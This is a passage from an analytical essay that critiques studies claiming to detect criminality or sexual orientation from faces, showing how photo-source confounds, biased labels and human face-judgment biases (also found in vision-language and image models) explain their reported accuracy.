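Wu and Zhang next checked whether a network might have learned to recognize cameras, since a digital camera leaves a faint pattern in its images. They covered any such patterns with random noise and measured the accuracy again. In the table, σ is the strength of the noise, which becomes visible at σ = 0.03.

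| Classifier | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.51% | 82.65% | 76.88% |
| Support vector machine, all measurements | 88.98% | 81.03% | 73.11% |
| Support vector machine, landmarks only | 82.99% | 81.52% | 79.31% |
| Logistic regression, landmarks only | 83.71% | 80.19% | 77.45% |
| Nearest neighbors, landmarks only | 79.16% | 78.03% | 76.81% |

Every classifier still beats 60.7% under the heaviest noise, so faint camera patterns cannot explain the whole result, though they might explain some of it. The neural network loses almost 13 points, while the landmark-only support vector machine loses fewer than four and ends up ahead. Much of the network's original lead therefore seems to have come from fine detail in the pictures. Noise hides fine detail from both the faces and the cameras, so this test cannot show which of them the network relied on.

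*Craniofacial superimposition*, a review of methods for matching skulls to photographs, explains that the distance between camera and face changes the relative size of the features in the picture. Wu and Zhang treat landmarks as independent of the camera, because the corner of an eye is in the same place whatever device records it. Their reasoning holds for the electronic traces a device leaves in a picture, but not for the camera's position. They aligned the faces with a transformation that can shift, rotate, stretch or slant a picture but cannot undo perspective. If company photographers tended to stand farther back than those who took the government photographs, the measured faces would differ even if the men's real faces did not. Distance also affects how people judge a face. *Focal Length Affects Depicted Shape and Perception of Facial Images* describes an experiment by Bryan and colleagues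 in which viewers rated faces photographed from 45 cm as less trustworthy than faces photographed from 135 cm.

In the last check, Wu and Zhang took four casual photographs of each of ten male students in different surroundings, and the classifiers gave consistent results more than 83% of the time. This is a proper test of reliability, but the result is unimpressive. In the main data, the network wrongly flagged about 7% of non-criminals. If it had flagged 7% of the students' photographs at random, two pictures of the same student would have received the same label 87% of the time, because almost every label would have been "non-criminal". All four pictures would have matched about 75% of the time, and ten students are too few to distinguish that from 83%. Wu and Zhang do not report how many of the 40 photographs the classifiers labelled criminal, which would have been more useful to know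 because the pictures came from neither of the original sources.

### Smiles, social class and the authors' reply

The first reactions were mostly about history and misuse. The AI researcher Kate Crawford called the paper "literal phrenology" in The Intercept's *Troubling study says artificial intelligence can predict who will be criminals* (2016). *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, placed it in the long tradition of physiognomy, the belief that a face reveals its owner's character. But critics had to look at the photographs to find out what the classifiers had detected, because the link to physiognomy did not show this.

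Wu and Zhang published three facial measurements that differed between the groups. They rescaled each to run from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, calculated from the published variances. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average.

| Measurement | Criminals | Non-criminals | Gap in standard deviations |
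|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.581 | 0.486 | 0.65 |
| Angle from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth | 0.296 | 0.386 | 0.72 |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.389 | 0.412 | 0.18 |

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, concludes that the classifiers were telling the sets of photographs apart largely by whether the men were smiling. When people smile, the corners of the mouth move apart and the upper lip straightens. This widens the angle and reduces the curvature, which is how the non-criminals differ from the criminals. The non-criminals' photographs came from websites, where companies and professionals use pictures that make a good impression, while the criminals' were government ID photographs, which are not chosen for that purpose.

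The measurements fit this explanation well. The two that a smile changes differ greatly between the groups, while the average eye distance, which a smile hardly changes, is almost the same in both. The pictures Wu and Zhang published also support it. The three sample criminals frown or scowl, while the three sample non-criminals smile faintly. Their composite faces, made by averaging each group, differ in the same way.

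Smiling is probably not the full explanation, though. If the mouth angles follow a bell curve in each group, the best cutoff on that angle alone would classify a balanced set of photographs with only about 64% accuracy. The network could use much more of an expression than one angle, but nobody has shown that expression alone would give it 90% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang compared the full distribution of each measurement instead of the averages, eye distance differed between the groups almost as much as lip curvature did. Camera distance or another difference between the photo sources may explain this.

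In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017), Wu and Zhang wrote that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling and sadness, but not for faint ones such as a relaxed or strained look. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal composites and thought only that these faces looked more relaxed. Wu and Zhang suggested that Western and Chinese viewers may read the same face differently. This may be true, but it doesn't support the original claim, because a relaxed look is still an expression, and the same man can look relaxed in one photograph and tense in the next. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* describes a commercial face-reading app that rated a man's temperament as "choleric-melancholic", then as "sanguine-phlegmatic" when he smiled for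 a second picture in the same clothes and light.

The reply also explains the difference in sources more clearly than the original paper did. The criminals' pictures were ordinary government ID photographs, not mugshots. Most of the non-criminals' pictures were official portraits that organizations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken for their websites.

Critics had noticed white collars on some of the men. Wu and Zhang answered that the classifiers never saw the collars, since they had cropped the pictures to the face. But they apologized for not controlling for social class, which they had no information about, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could. Class may show in a face through diet, dental care, grooming or outdoor work, but it probably couldn't account for the result on its own. If only 5% of the criminals had degrees, compared with half of the non-criminals,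 a classifier that recognized graduates perfectly and called everyone else a criminal would be right about 68% of the time.

Photos people choose of themselves can contain more clues to class than the face alone. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which participants guessed from photos whether someone was rich. They were right about 57% of the time with dating-site photos but only 51.5% with photos taken under standardized conditions.

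Wu and Zhang's most important concession was that it had been "a serious oversight" to treat a court conviction as the truth about who is a criminal. A defendant's face, for example, may affect the verdict. They still maintained that trained experts could produce labels free of such influence, and that statistical methods can correct even systematic errors in labels. They did not say how anyone could have done this for their own 730 photographs.

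They also tried to calm fears about the classifier by calculating how likely a man who tests positive is to be a criminal. They took the network's detection rate as 89% and its false-alarm rate as 7%, and used China's crime rate, 0.36%, as the share of criminals. Among 100,000 men, 360 would then be criminals, and the network would flag 320 of them, along with about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. Only 320 of the roughly 7,295 flagged men, or 4.39%, would be criminals.

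The arithmetic is right, and it corrects journalists who had read 89% as the chance that a flagged man is a criminal, but it is a much weaker defense of the study. The calculation uses a yearly crime rate of 0.36%, which is not the share of men who ever break the law. If that share were 5%, the chance that a flagged man is a criminal would rise from 4.39% to 40%. The calculation also assumes that the 89% and 7% would hold for new photographs from other sources, which is disputed. If they did hold, a man with a positive result would be about 12 times as likely to be a criminal as the average man, which would be astonishing to learn from a face. The calculation shows that a test for something rare produces many false alarms, but it cannot show whether the classifier detects criminality.

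At one point in their reply, Wu and Zhang change the construct, writing that their only motive was to find out whether a machine can acquire humanlike first impressions of faces. In the original paper, they had asked which features reveal a person's propensity for crime and concluded that classifiers can make "reliable inference on criminality". Looking like a criminal and being one are different constructs and need different labels. A study of first impressions would train a model on people's ratings of faces rather than on convictions.

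Wu and Zhang collected ratings, but only of artificial faces. They found that the criminals' faces varied more than the non-criminals' and that no single average face was typical of either group, so they sorted the photographs into clusters of similar faces and made a composite of each. This gave four criminal composites and three non-criminal ones. Fifty Chinese students, who did not know that the faces were artificial, scored each one −1 if it looked more like a criminal and +1 if not. Average scores ranged from −0.98 to −0.28 for the criminal composites and from 0.66 to 0.98 for the non-criminal ones. The students evidently saw a difference between the groups, but they would have been just as likely to agree if the difference was in how relaxed the faces looked. Bowyer and colleagues note more generally that viewers can agree about a face and still be wrong about the person.

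Wu and Zhang propose a "law of normality", by which law-abiding people's faces resemble one another more than criminals' faces do. The source of the photos could also explain this difference, since portraits that companies take for their websites share a purpose and a style that could make the faces look more alike.

### Mugshots against ordinary photographs

In 2020, Hashemi and Hall's *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* reported even higher accuracy with a weaker design. Hashemi and Hall trained neural networks on 10,000 photographs, half of them labeled criminal. Their best network was right 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

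The researchers took the criminal half from a mugshot database kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the other half from five collections used in face recognition and detection research. They cropped all the pictures to the face, converted them to grayscale and resized them to 128 by 128 pixels. They deleted by hand any non-criminal picture without a neutral expression, so smiling is a less likely explanation here than in the Chinese study.

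Bowyer and colleagues list other differences, each of which matches the labels perfectly:

| | "Criminal" pictures | "Non-criminal" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One NIST mugshot database | Five other collections |
| What the camera recorded | Printed photographs | Living people |
| Camera | The same model for every print | Various |
| File format | PNG, which keeps all detail | JPEG, which loses some |
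| Original color | Gray | Color, which the researchers converted to gray |

Any one of these could leave a trace that a neural network can find. Resizing may have added another. Hashemi and Hall had to shrink every mugshot, because all of them were at least 238 pixels wide. Some of the other pictures were only 87 pixels wide and had to be enlarged, which blurs a picture.

Repeated faces may also have raised the network's accuracy. Hashemi and Hall report starting with 8,401 mugshots, but Bowyer and colleagues found that NIST lists 3,248 images of 1,573 people, and they could not explain the discrepancy. If the NIST figures are right, a set of 5,000 mugshots must contain many pictures of the same people. Some people would then appear in both the training and test data, so the network could recognize faces it had already seen.

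Hashemi and Hall ran one informative control. Women made up 25% of the non-criminals but only 4% of the criminals, so a network could have gained accuracy by recognizing women. When they retrained the network on men alone, it still classified about 96% of the pictures correctly, which rules out gender as the main cue. They acknowledged that the pictures came from different sources, but thought the differences were negligible in most cases and wrote that these might have "slightly contributed" to the result. In their conclusion, they said that an ideal dataset would have the same camera and conditions for every picture, which theirs did not.

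The label was also poor, because US police take mugshots when they book someone after an arrest, before any trial. Bowyer and colleagues searched the NIST database's documentation for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them. They also point out that police took mugshots of Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. after arresting them for peaceful protest.

Hashemi and Hall later withdrew the article, but for a different reason. Their *Retraction Note* (2020) gives only one reason, which is that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. The note does not mention the photographs' sources, so someone who reads only the note could think the finding still stands.

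The data behind a third claim never became available for examination. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a doctoral student who was a former New York police officer had built software to predict whether someone was "likely going to be a criminal". Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020) quotes part of the announcement, in which the university said that the software worked with "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" and would help police prevent crime. According to Wired's *An Algorithm That ‘Predicts’ Criminality Based on a Face Sparks a Furor* (2020), the university expected the paper to appear in a Springer Nature collection. After an outcry, the university took the announcement down at the researchers' request and said that the researchers were revising the paper.

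The claims of 80% accuracy and no racial bias mean little without the data. If four-fifths of the test photographs showed non-criminals, a program that never flagged anyone would also be 80% accurate. The claim of no racial bias depends on the labels, as it did in the audits of COMPAS.

Bowyer and colleagues built a deliberately meaningless criminality detector to show how easily a difference in sources can produce such results. They took 1,721 mugshots from the NIST database and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection of web photographs. They described each picture by the directions of the edges between light and dark in small patches, a technique much older and cruder than a neural network. They trained a support vector machine on 60% of the pictures, and it distinguished "criminals" from "non-criminals" in the rest with 95.86% accuracy.

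They next tested the trained classifier on 689 pictures from FERET, a third research collection. They had no reason to think the people in these pictures were criminals, but the classifier labeled 63% of them criminal. If it had learned to recognize criminals, it should have flagged almost none. It had presumably learned what mugshots look like, and most of the FERET pictures, which also show people from the front, resembled mugshots more than web photographs.

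The experiment shows that a difference in sources is enough to produce accuracy in the mid-90s. Other factors may still have contributed to the earlier results, although Bowyer and colleagues call it "infinitely more likely" that the networks used only such differences. The experiment bears most directly on Hashemi and Hall, who used the same mugshot database. Wu and Zhang's two sets were more alike, and nobody has tried their classifiers on a large third set of ordinary Chinese ID photographs. Such a test would be inexpensive and would give a more reliable false-positive rate for their base-rate calculation. If their network flagged 63% of innocent men instead of 7%, a man who tested positive would have a 0.5% chance of being a criminal, compared with the base rate of 0.36%.

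Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper that claims to predict a label from images if the examples of each label come from wholly different sources. This rule would have stopped both published studies. It would also have caught a mistake in kinship research, where programs try to tell from two faces whether the people are related. In one widely used dataset, the creators had cropped each parent-child pair from the same photograph. Lopez and colleagues showed that comparing the colors in the two pictures, without analyzing the faces, could beat several published programs.

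The rule is a reasonable minimum standard, but a study can follow it and still have the same problem. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pictures of criminals and 1,000 of other people. Source A supplies 950 of the criminals and 50 of the others, and source B supplies the rest. Both sources contain both labels, so the study follows the rule. Yet a classifier that recognizes only the source will be right 95% of the time. A better standard would require researchers to report how well the source alone predicts the label and to claim credit only for accuracy beyond that. Neither standard addresses wrong labels, because even if all the pictures come from one police department, their labels still include that department's errors.

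Researchers still publish studies that break the rule. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024) used Illinois prison photographs for the criminals and a separate face database for the non-criminals, and reported 93% accuracy. They recognized that a network can learn false associations, and hoped to avoid this by training on separate regions of the face, such as the nose, the ears, and the mouth and chin. But a difference in camera or lighting affects every region of a picture. They also cite a paper by Bowyer and colleagues as demonstrating the potential of such systems, but that paper argues nearly the opposite.

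### One person, five photographs

Bowyer and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that no experiment could succeed because the task has no coherent definition. They ask the reader to imagine five photographs of one person. In photograph A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In B, they have thought of a perfect crime and decided to commit it. In C, they have committed it and have not been caught. In D, they are in prison after a conviction, and in E, they have served their sentence and been released. Which photographs a developer should label "criminal" depends on what the word means.

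| Meaning of "criminal" | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lasting disposition to commit crimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has decided to commit a crime | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has committed a crime | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a conviction | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is serving a sentence | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Bowyer and colleagues argue that each choice requires the developer to accept an absurd assumption. Labeling all five photographs criminal implies that some people are born criminals. Any other choice implies that a decision, an act or a verdict changes a person's face, and the last row implies that release from prison changes it back.

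The second half of this argument is weak because a feature can help predict a label without changing when the label does. Professional basketball players are tall before, during and after their careers, and height is still a good predictor of who plays professionally. Similarly, a stable facial feature could in principle predict who will have a conviction at some point in life, without the verdict changing anyone's appearance. "Has a conviction on the day of the photograph" is a clear label, whether or not a face can predict it.

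The first half also requires the developer to assume more than is necessary. A disposition to break the law might develop in childhood and make crime more likely without making it certain, so the developer need not believe that anyone is born a criminal. The developer does need a reason to think that the disposition shows in the face, and so far the evidence that it does is very poor.

The five photographs expose a fault in the studies. The studies' titles and conclusions are about a disposition (the first row of the table), but their labels record convictions, arrests or wanted notices. The same person would be labeled a non-criminal in photograph A and a criminal in photograph D, despite having the same disposition and much the same face. In that sense the label is badly chosen, and a developer could fix this by stating which row of the table the score is supposed to measure.

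A second thought experiment is a stronger objection to the construct itself. Marijuana is illegal under US federal law but legal to use in some states. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, the states one by one made it a crime for a man to rape his wife. A person's legal status can therefore change when they cross a state line or when a legislature votes. If "criminality" means breaking the law, it depends partly on what the law is, so examining the person alone could not measure it.

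A researcher could avoid this objection by choosing a narrower trait, such as readiness to use violence, that does not depend on how a state defines its offenses. A score for that trait could at least be right or wrong about someone, but none of these studies took this approach. Wu and Zhang's criminal class includes murderers, kidnappers, thieves, forgers and corrupt officials, and there is little reason to think that a single disposition explains all their crimes. On Borsboom's account, a test can measure only an attribute that exists, so a score for criminality in this broad sense may not measure anything.

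Bowyer and colleagues weaken their own claim of impossibility in two places. They suggest that a more convincing study could, for example, compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, which would be possible only if the question made sense. They also mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can cause both unusual facial features and antisocial behavior. A weak link between faces and crime is therefore possible through a known biological cause, although they note that the vast majority of criminals have no such condition.

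A link like this would be weak. For example, if 5% of offenders and 1% of other people had a condition visible in the face, a classifier that detected the condition perfectly would still sort an equal mix of offenders and others with only 52% accuracy.

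## When appearance itself influences the label

Even if one police department photographed everyone with the same camera and lighting, in the same shirt and with a blank expression, a classifier could still learn to predict convictions from the pictures. This could happen even if a criminal disposition never shows in anyone's face, because witnesses, police officers, jurors and judges look at faces too. If their judgments make people who look untrustworthy more likely to be arrested and convicted, an untrustworthy look will predict a conviction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, including Alexander Todorov, a psychologist known for research on first impressions, brought this explanation into the debate about criminality classifiers.

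### Three paths between face and label

A correlation between faces and convictions can arise in at least three ways:

- **Trait to face.** A disposition to offend shows in the face, and also leads to crimes and so to convictions.
- **Face to label.** The face has nothing to do with conduct, but it affects the people who decide on arrests, verdicts and sentences.
- **Social class to both.** Poverty can show in a face, and it also affects how heavily the police patrol someone's street and whether that person can pay for a lawyer.

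A classifier trained on convictions would work in all three cases. Other kinds of data could tell them apart:

| Source of the correlation | If nobody who decides sees the face | If an experimenter changes only the photograph in a case file | If researchers compare people of the same social class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait to face | Correlation remains | Decisions stay the same | Correlation remains |
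| Face to label | Correlation disappears | Decisions change | Correlation remains |
| Social class to both | Correlation remains | Decisions stay the same | Correlation disappears |

Several paths may operate at once, and the correlation would then shrink without disappearing. Labels from people who never saw the face are also hard to get. A judge who decides from written records alone still rules only on defendants whom a police officer saw and chose to arrest.

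A face can even affect conduct through the way other people respond to it. In four studies with 325 participants, *Inferring Whether Officials Are Corruptible From Looking at Their Faces* compared US officials with records of corruption or campaign-finance violations to officials with clean records. Strangers who saw only photographs thought the first group looked more corruptible, dishonest and selfish, but about equally competent and ambitious. Changing the width of a photographed face changed how corruptible it looked. Perhaps investigators look harder at officials with such faces, or perhaps people offer these officials more bribes and they take more as a result. In that second case, the conviction would be an accurate record of conduct, and the face would predict it only because of what other people expected.

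Bias of this kind matters more when people share impressions. If one judge distrusted thin lips and another distrusted full ones, their errors would partly cancel out over many cases. Todorov's review *Face evaluation* (2025) describes judgments of faces as remarkably consistent across time and cultures. Flowe (2012), in *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions*, found that the faces people rated as criminal-looking also struck them as less trustworthy and more dominant, both in police mugshots and in controlled photographs. The impressions are therefore fairly reliable, but this consistency doesn't show whether they are valid.

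Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 men, including 1,000 offenders, and differ only in that the first group looks less trustworthy. Courts convict 300 offenders and 90 innocent men in the first group, and 200 offenders and 45 innocent men in the second. If a researcher drew equal numbers of convicted and unconvicted men from the combined groups, a classifier that recognized only the untrustworthy look would be right about 56% of the time. A bias of this size could produce a publishable false finding in a well-matched study, but it could not produce the accuracy of about 90% that Wu and Zhang got using photographs from different sources.

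### Judges and mug shots

The best evidence that faces affect legal decisions comes from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studies judges' decisions there about whom to jail before trial. The sheriff's office photographs everyone from the front against a gray background, so detained and released defendants have the same kind of picture. It takes the pictures before the hearing, so the judge's decision cannot have changed how anyone looked in them.

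Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network on 22,696 cases to predict the decision from the mug shot alone, and tested it on 9,604 cases involving other people. When they paired a detained defendant with a released one at random, the network gave the detained defendant the higher score 62.5% of the time. This measure, called AUC, is 50% for guessing. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 78%. The network that used only the face therefore gained 12.5 points over guessing, or 45% of the full model's 28-point gain. It explained 27% as much of the variance as the full model did.

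Judges detained 23.3% of all defendants. The rate was 20.4 percentage points higher among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores than among the quarter with the lowest. It was only 4.8 points higher for people arrested for violent crimes than for those arrested for other crimes. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers had set aside 19,009 cases until the journal accepted their article, and these gave similar results.

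The network's score predicted detention nearly as well after the researchers controlled for age, gender, race, skin tone and other people's ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked. To find out what else the score reflected, they generated pairs of artificial mug shots that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. Paid participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher chance, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from a little above 50% to almost 70%, and many of them said that one face looked better groomed. New pairs with grooming held constant revealed a second difference, in how wide or heavy the face was. In the real cases, the detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower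 for the heaviest-faced quarter than for the thinnest-faced.

These are still correlations, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment that changed only the photograph. Participants acting as judges saw a charge, an arrest record and a mug shot that the researchers had altered at random. They were more likely to detain defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy in the pictures. This is direct evidence that appearance influences the label, though only for volunteers whose decisions had no consequences.

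Someone who believes in face reading could argue that judges are right to look at faces because faces reveal who will commit another crime. The data give this view some support. Among released defendants, each additional percentage point in the predicted chance of detention was associated with a rearrest rate 0.61 points higher. The average prediction was 12.7% in the lowest quarter and 33.2% in the highest, so this slope implies a gap of about 12.5 percentage points in rearrest between them. A developer who trained a network on those rearrests could easily mistake it for a detector of criminality.

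Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether the face score's link with rearrest was strong enough to justify the judges' decisions. Judges detained 0.61 more defendants per hundred for each extra point of predicted rearrest risk, and 0.70 more for each extra point on the face score. If judges had used the face only as a sign of risk, each extra point on the face score would have to mean 0.6963 ÷ 0.6103 = 1.14 extra points of rearrest risk. That is almost twice the 0.61-point increase in rearrest risk that the researchers observed.

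The observed slope covers only released defendants, since nobody knows what the others would have done. For the slope to be 1.14 among all defendants, it would have to be 2.88 among the 23.3% whom judges detained:

0.767 × 0.6127 + 0.233 × 2.88 ≈ 1.14

A slope of 2.88 would mean that rearrest rates differed by 59 points between the highest and lowest quarters. The rates for people arrested for felonies and people arrested for lesser crimes differ by only 7.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider a 59-point gap implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

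This is a good argument that judges gave faces too much weight, but it does not explain why faces predicted rearrest at all. As the researchers point out, police officers may also go by appearance when they decide whom to arrest, so rearrest may have the same flaw as detention. Social class is another possible explanation. Ludwig and Mullainathan counted defendants as released if they went home without bail or paid it within three days, so people who could not raise the money counted as detained. Those people may also have been less able to get a haircut. The researchers checked whether grooming and heaviness were just proxies for socioeconomic status, drug use or mental health, and found that they did not seem to be. Class is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

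### Death sentences and small claims

Research on sentencing has given less consistent results. Wilson and Rule (2015), in *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, studied 742 people convicted of murder in Florida. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*, they matched 371 men on death row with men of the same age and race serving life sentences, all for first-degree murder. An online panel of 208 American adults rated the trustworthiness of each face from 1 (not at all) to 8 (very). The less trustworthy a man looked, the more likely he was to have been sentenced to death, even after the researchers controlled for attractiveness, facial maturity and facial width-to-height ratio.

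Wilson and Rule argued that the jurors could not have been trying to protect the public, because a life sentence would also have kept the men in prison. But murders differ in cruelty even when the charge is the same, and the researchers had matched the men only on age and race. The correlation could therefore exist because crueler men really do look less trustworthy. To address this, a second study used photographs of people who had been sentenced and later exonerated, and found the same link. If the result is right, it is strong evidence for the face-to-label path, because these people had no guilt for their faces to show.

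However, KVPR (2015) reports that the men's expressions ranged from scowls to toothy grins and that their prison uniforms were visible, so the photographs were probably taken after the trials. A man who has just been sentenced to death may look different from one who has not, so the sentence may have affected the men's faces rather than the reverse. The uniforms also mean that raters probably knew they were looking at inmates, contrary to the association's account.

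Later studies of the effect have produced conflicting results. *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions Are Associated With Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes* (2016) reports that people who saw only photographs of convicted criminals chose hypothetical sentences that matched the real ones, and that the apparent trustworthiness of the faces accounted for the match. But Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried three times to reproduce the Florida result and found little support for it. They used the original photographs in one study, several photographs of each man in another, and a larger group of men in the third. The choice of photograph also significantly affected how people judged the same man, which is a serious problem for any study with one picture per person. The Florida result is therefore weak evidence that faces affect real sentences, and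 the North Carolina study is much better evidence that they affect decisions about jail.

*The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime* cites research in which baby-faced defendants in small claims courts were more likely than others to win cases about intentional acts but less likely to win cases about negligence. The defendants' real traits could explain this only if baby-faced people were both more honest and more careless. It seems more likely that the people deciding the cases thought a baby-faced defendant too innocent to do harm on purpose but capable of doing it by accident.

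### Language models and image generators

An institution that lets a machine make the decision may not avoid these biases, because models trained on human pictures and writing can acquire them. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) studied CLIP models, which match images with text, and found that their associations with faces resembled human first impressions. For most attributes, the resemblance was closest in the models trained on the largest dataset, so more data of the same kind may strengthen this bias.

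Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested chatbot models in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. Most used computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had identified the features that make people look trustworthy or competent, and varied them to produce a series of versions of each face. A model saw two versions and had to choose which person was, for example, more trustworthy. Neither face belonged to a real person, so there was no correct answer, and any consistent choice could only reflect an association with appearance.

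GPT-4o chose the face that people find more trustworthy in 73% of trials. It did so in 97% of trials when the two faces differed by six standard deviations on the relevant features, 68% at four, and 53%, about chance, at two. When asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7% of 540 trials. This rate fell from 91% for the most different pairs to chance for the most similar. In 66% of trials with photographs of rhesus macaques, it judged the monkeys that people had rated as nice to be more trustworthy.

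The researchers did not put the questions about crime to any other model. They tested three newer models on competence and on practical decisions, such as whom to hire as a university president or whose startup to fund:

| Model | Named the more competent-looking person as more competent | Recommended the more competent-looking person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
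| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The newer models were at least as biased as GPT-4o, so better reasoning had not removed the bias. Models released since then may behave differently. Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier ratings of the same faces that people would choose the more competent-looking face in only about 63% of trials, but they did not test people on the identical task.

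Forcing a choice between two faces may exaggerate the bias, because a slight leaning can decide every trial. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-4o to rate some of the faces for competence on a nine-point scale, and the pattern remained. They did not report a similar check for the crime questions, which they chose from a larger set because GPT-4o was willing to answer them. One of those questions asked which person was more likely to be arrested for trafficking. If the police do arrest people who look untrustworthy, choosing the less trustworthy-looking person could correctly predict arrests, but it would be an error to treat that choice as information about who traffics people.

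*Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate the effect of a face from the facts of a case. The researchers combined mugshots of Illinois prisoners with summaries of unrelated Indian bail cases and asked four open models whether to grant bail. They paired every case with faces from four groups, Black and white men and women. The faces therefore carried no information about the cases, so if a model's answer changes when only the face changes, the face caused the change. The models did badly overall, and when they wrongly refused bail, they were highly confident about 68% of the time. That figure alone does not show how much the faces contributed, since a model can also misread the text. When the researchers later trained the models on bail decisions, they blocked out the images so that the models could learn only from the facts of the case.

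Image generators can also contain a stereotype of the criminal face. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave image models AI-generated portraits and asked for versions that looked like someone with a criminal record and someone without one. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. At first it was right about 97% of the time on images from OpenAI's model, but that model had been adding mugshot backgrounds and police placards, which alone could explain the result. The researchers therefore rewrote the request to forbid text, numbers, signs, placards and mugshot-style pictures. They also tried a request without these restrictions, for a character in a thriller who turns out to be innocent or to have a criminal record.

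| Request | OpenAI | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without a criminal record, no restrictions | 97% | 83% | 54% |
| The same, with placards and mugshots forbidden | 86% | 77% | Not reported |
| Character in a thriller, no restrictions | 87% | 71% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the classifier stayed near 50% when the researchers asked it to distinguish two halves of the same set. The results with placards forbidden have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The ban also didn't cover clothing, tattoos, stubble or scowls, any of which a classifier could use. In the unrestricted test, OpenAI's model refused 79% of the requests to make someone look Black and criminal, but only 17% of those for someone Black and innocent, so the criminal images that remained may not have been typical.

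Whatever its exact value, the accuracy measures a stereotype in the image model, not a trait of any person. The starting portraits showed nobody real, and the researchers requested both versions of the same faces, so a disposition to commit crimes cannot have caused the difference between the sets. Qwen's results are close to chance on the first request, which suggests that the stereotype varies between models.

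### Labels that people supply about themselves

When people report a trait themselves, police officers and judges don't decide the label. Several well-known studies have trained face classifiers on self-reported labels, and their defenders have a better case than the researchers who used convictions.

The most controversial of these papers concerned sexual orientation. According to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a draft in September 2017, and the journal that had accepted it re-examined it after a public outcry. The paper appeared in 2018. Wang and Kosinski used photographs from a dating site and labeled each user by the sex of the partners they were looking for. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time. With five photographs of each man, it was right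 91% of the time. People who saw one photograph of each man were right 61% of the time.

This label is much better than a conviction because dating-site users have a strong reason to be truthful about whom they want to meet, and no official decides the answer by looking at them. Wang and Kosinski also checked whether the classifier had merely learned what photographs on one website look like. They tested it on gay men's Facebook photographs. It could distinguish these from straight men's dating photographs 74% of the time, but could hardly distinguish them from gay men's dating photographs. The studies of criminality in the previous section had no comparable check.

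Even with a good label, we still don't know what in the picture predicts it. Wang and Kosinski favored the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But people choose their hairstyles, glasses and makeup, and they pick dating photographs to attract a particular audience. Scientific American describes research in which people guessed men's sexual orientation from photographs that friends had posted, and were right only 52% of the time. This suggests that people's guesses depend heavily on the choice of picture, though a classifier might still find something that people miss.

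John Leuner tested the classifier's result in *A Replication Study* (2019), using 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. His neural network was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. A model given only heavily blurred pictures was still right 63% and 72% of the time. Much of the information therefore came from brightness and color, so bone structure cannot have been the only source. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that a single question about eyeshadow could identify the lesbian in a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman 63% of the time. Six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70%.

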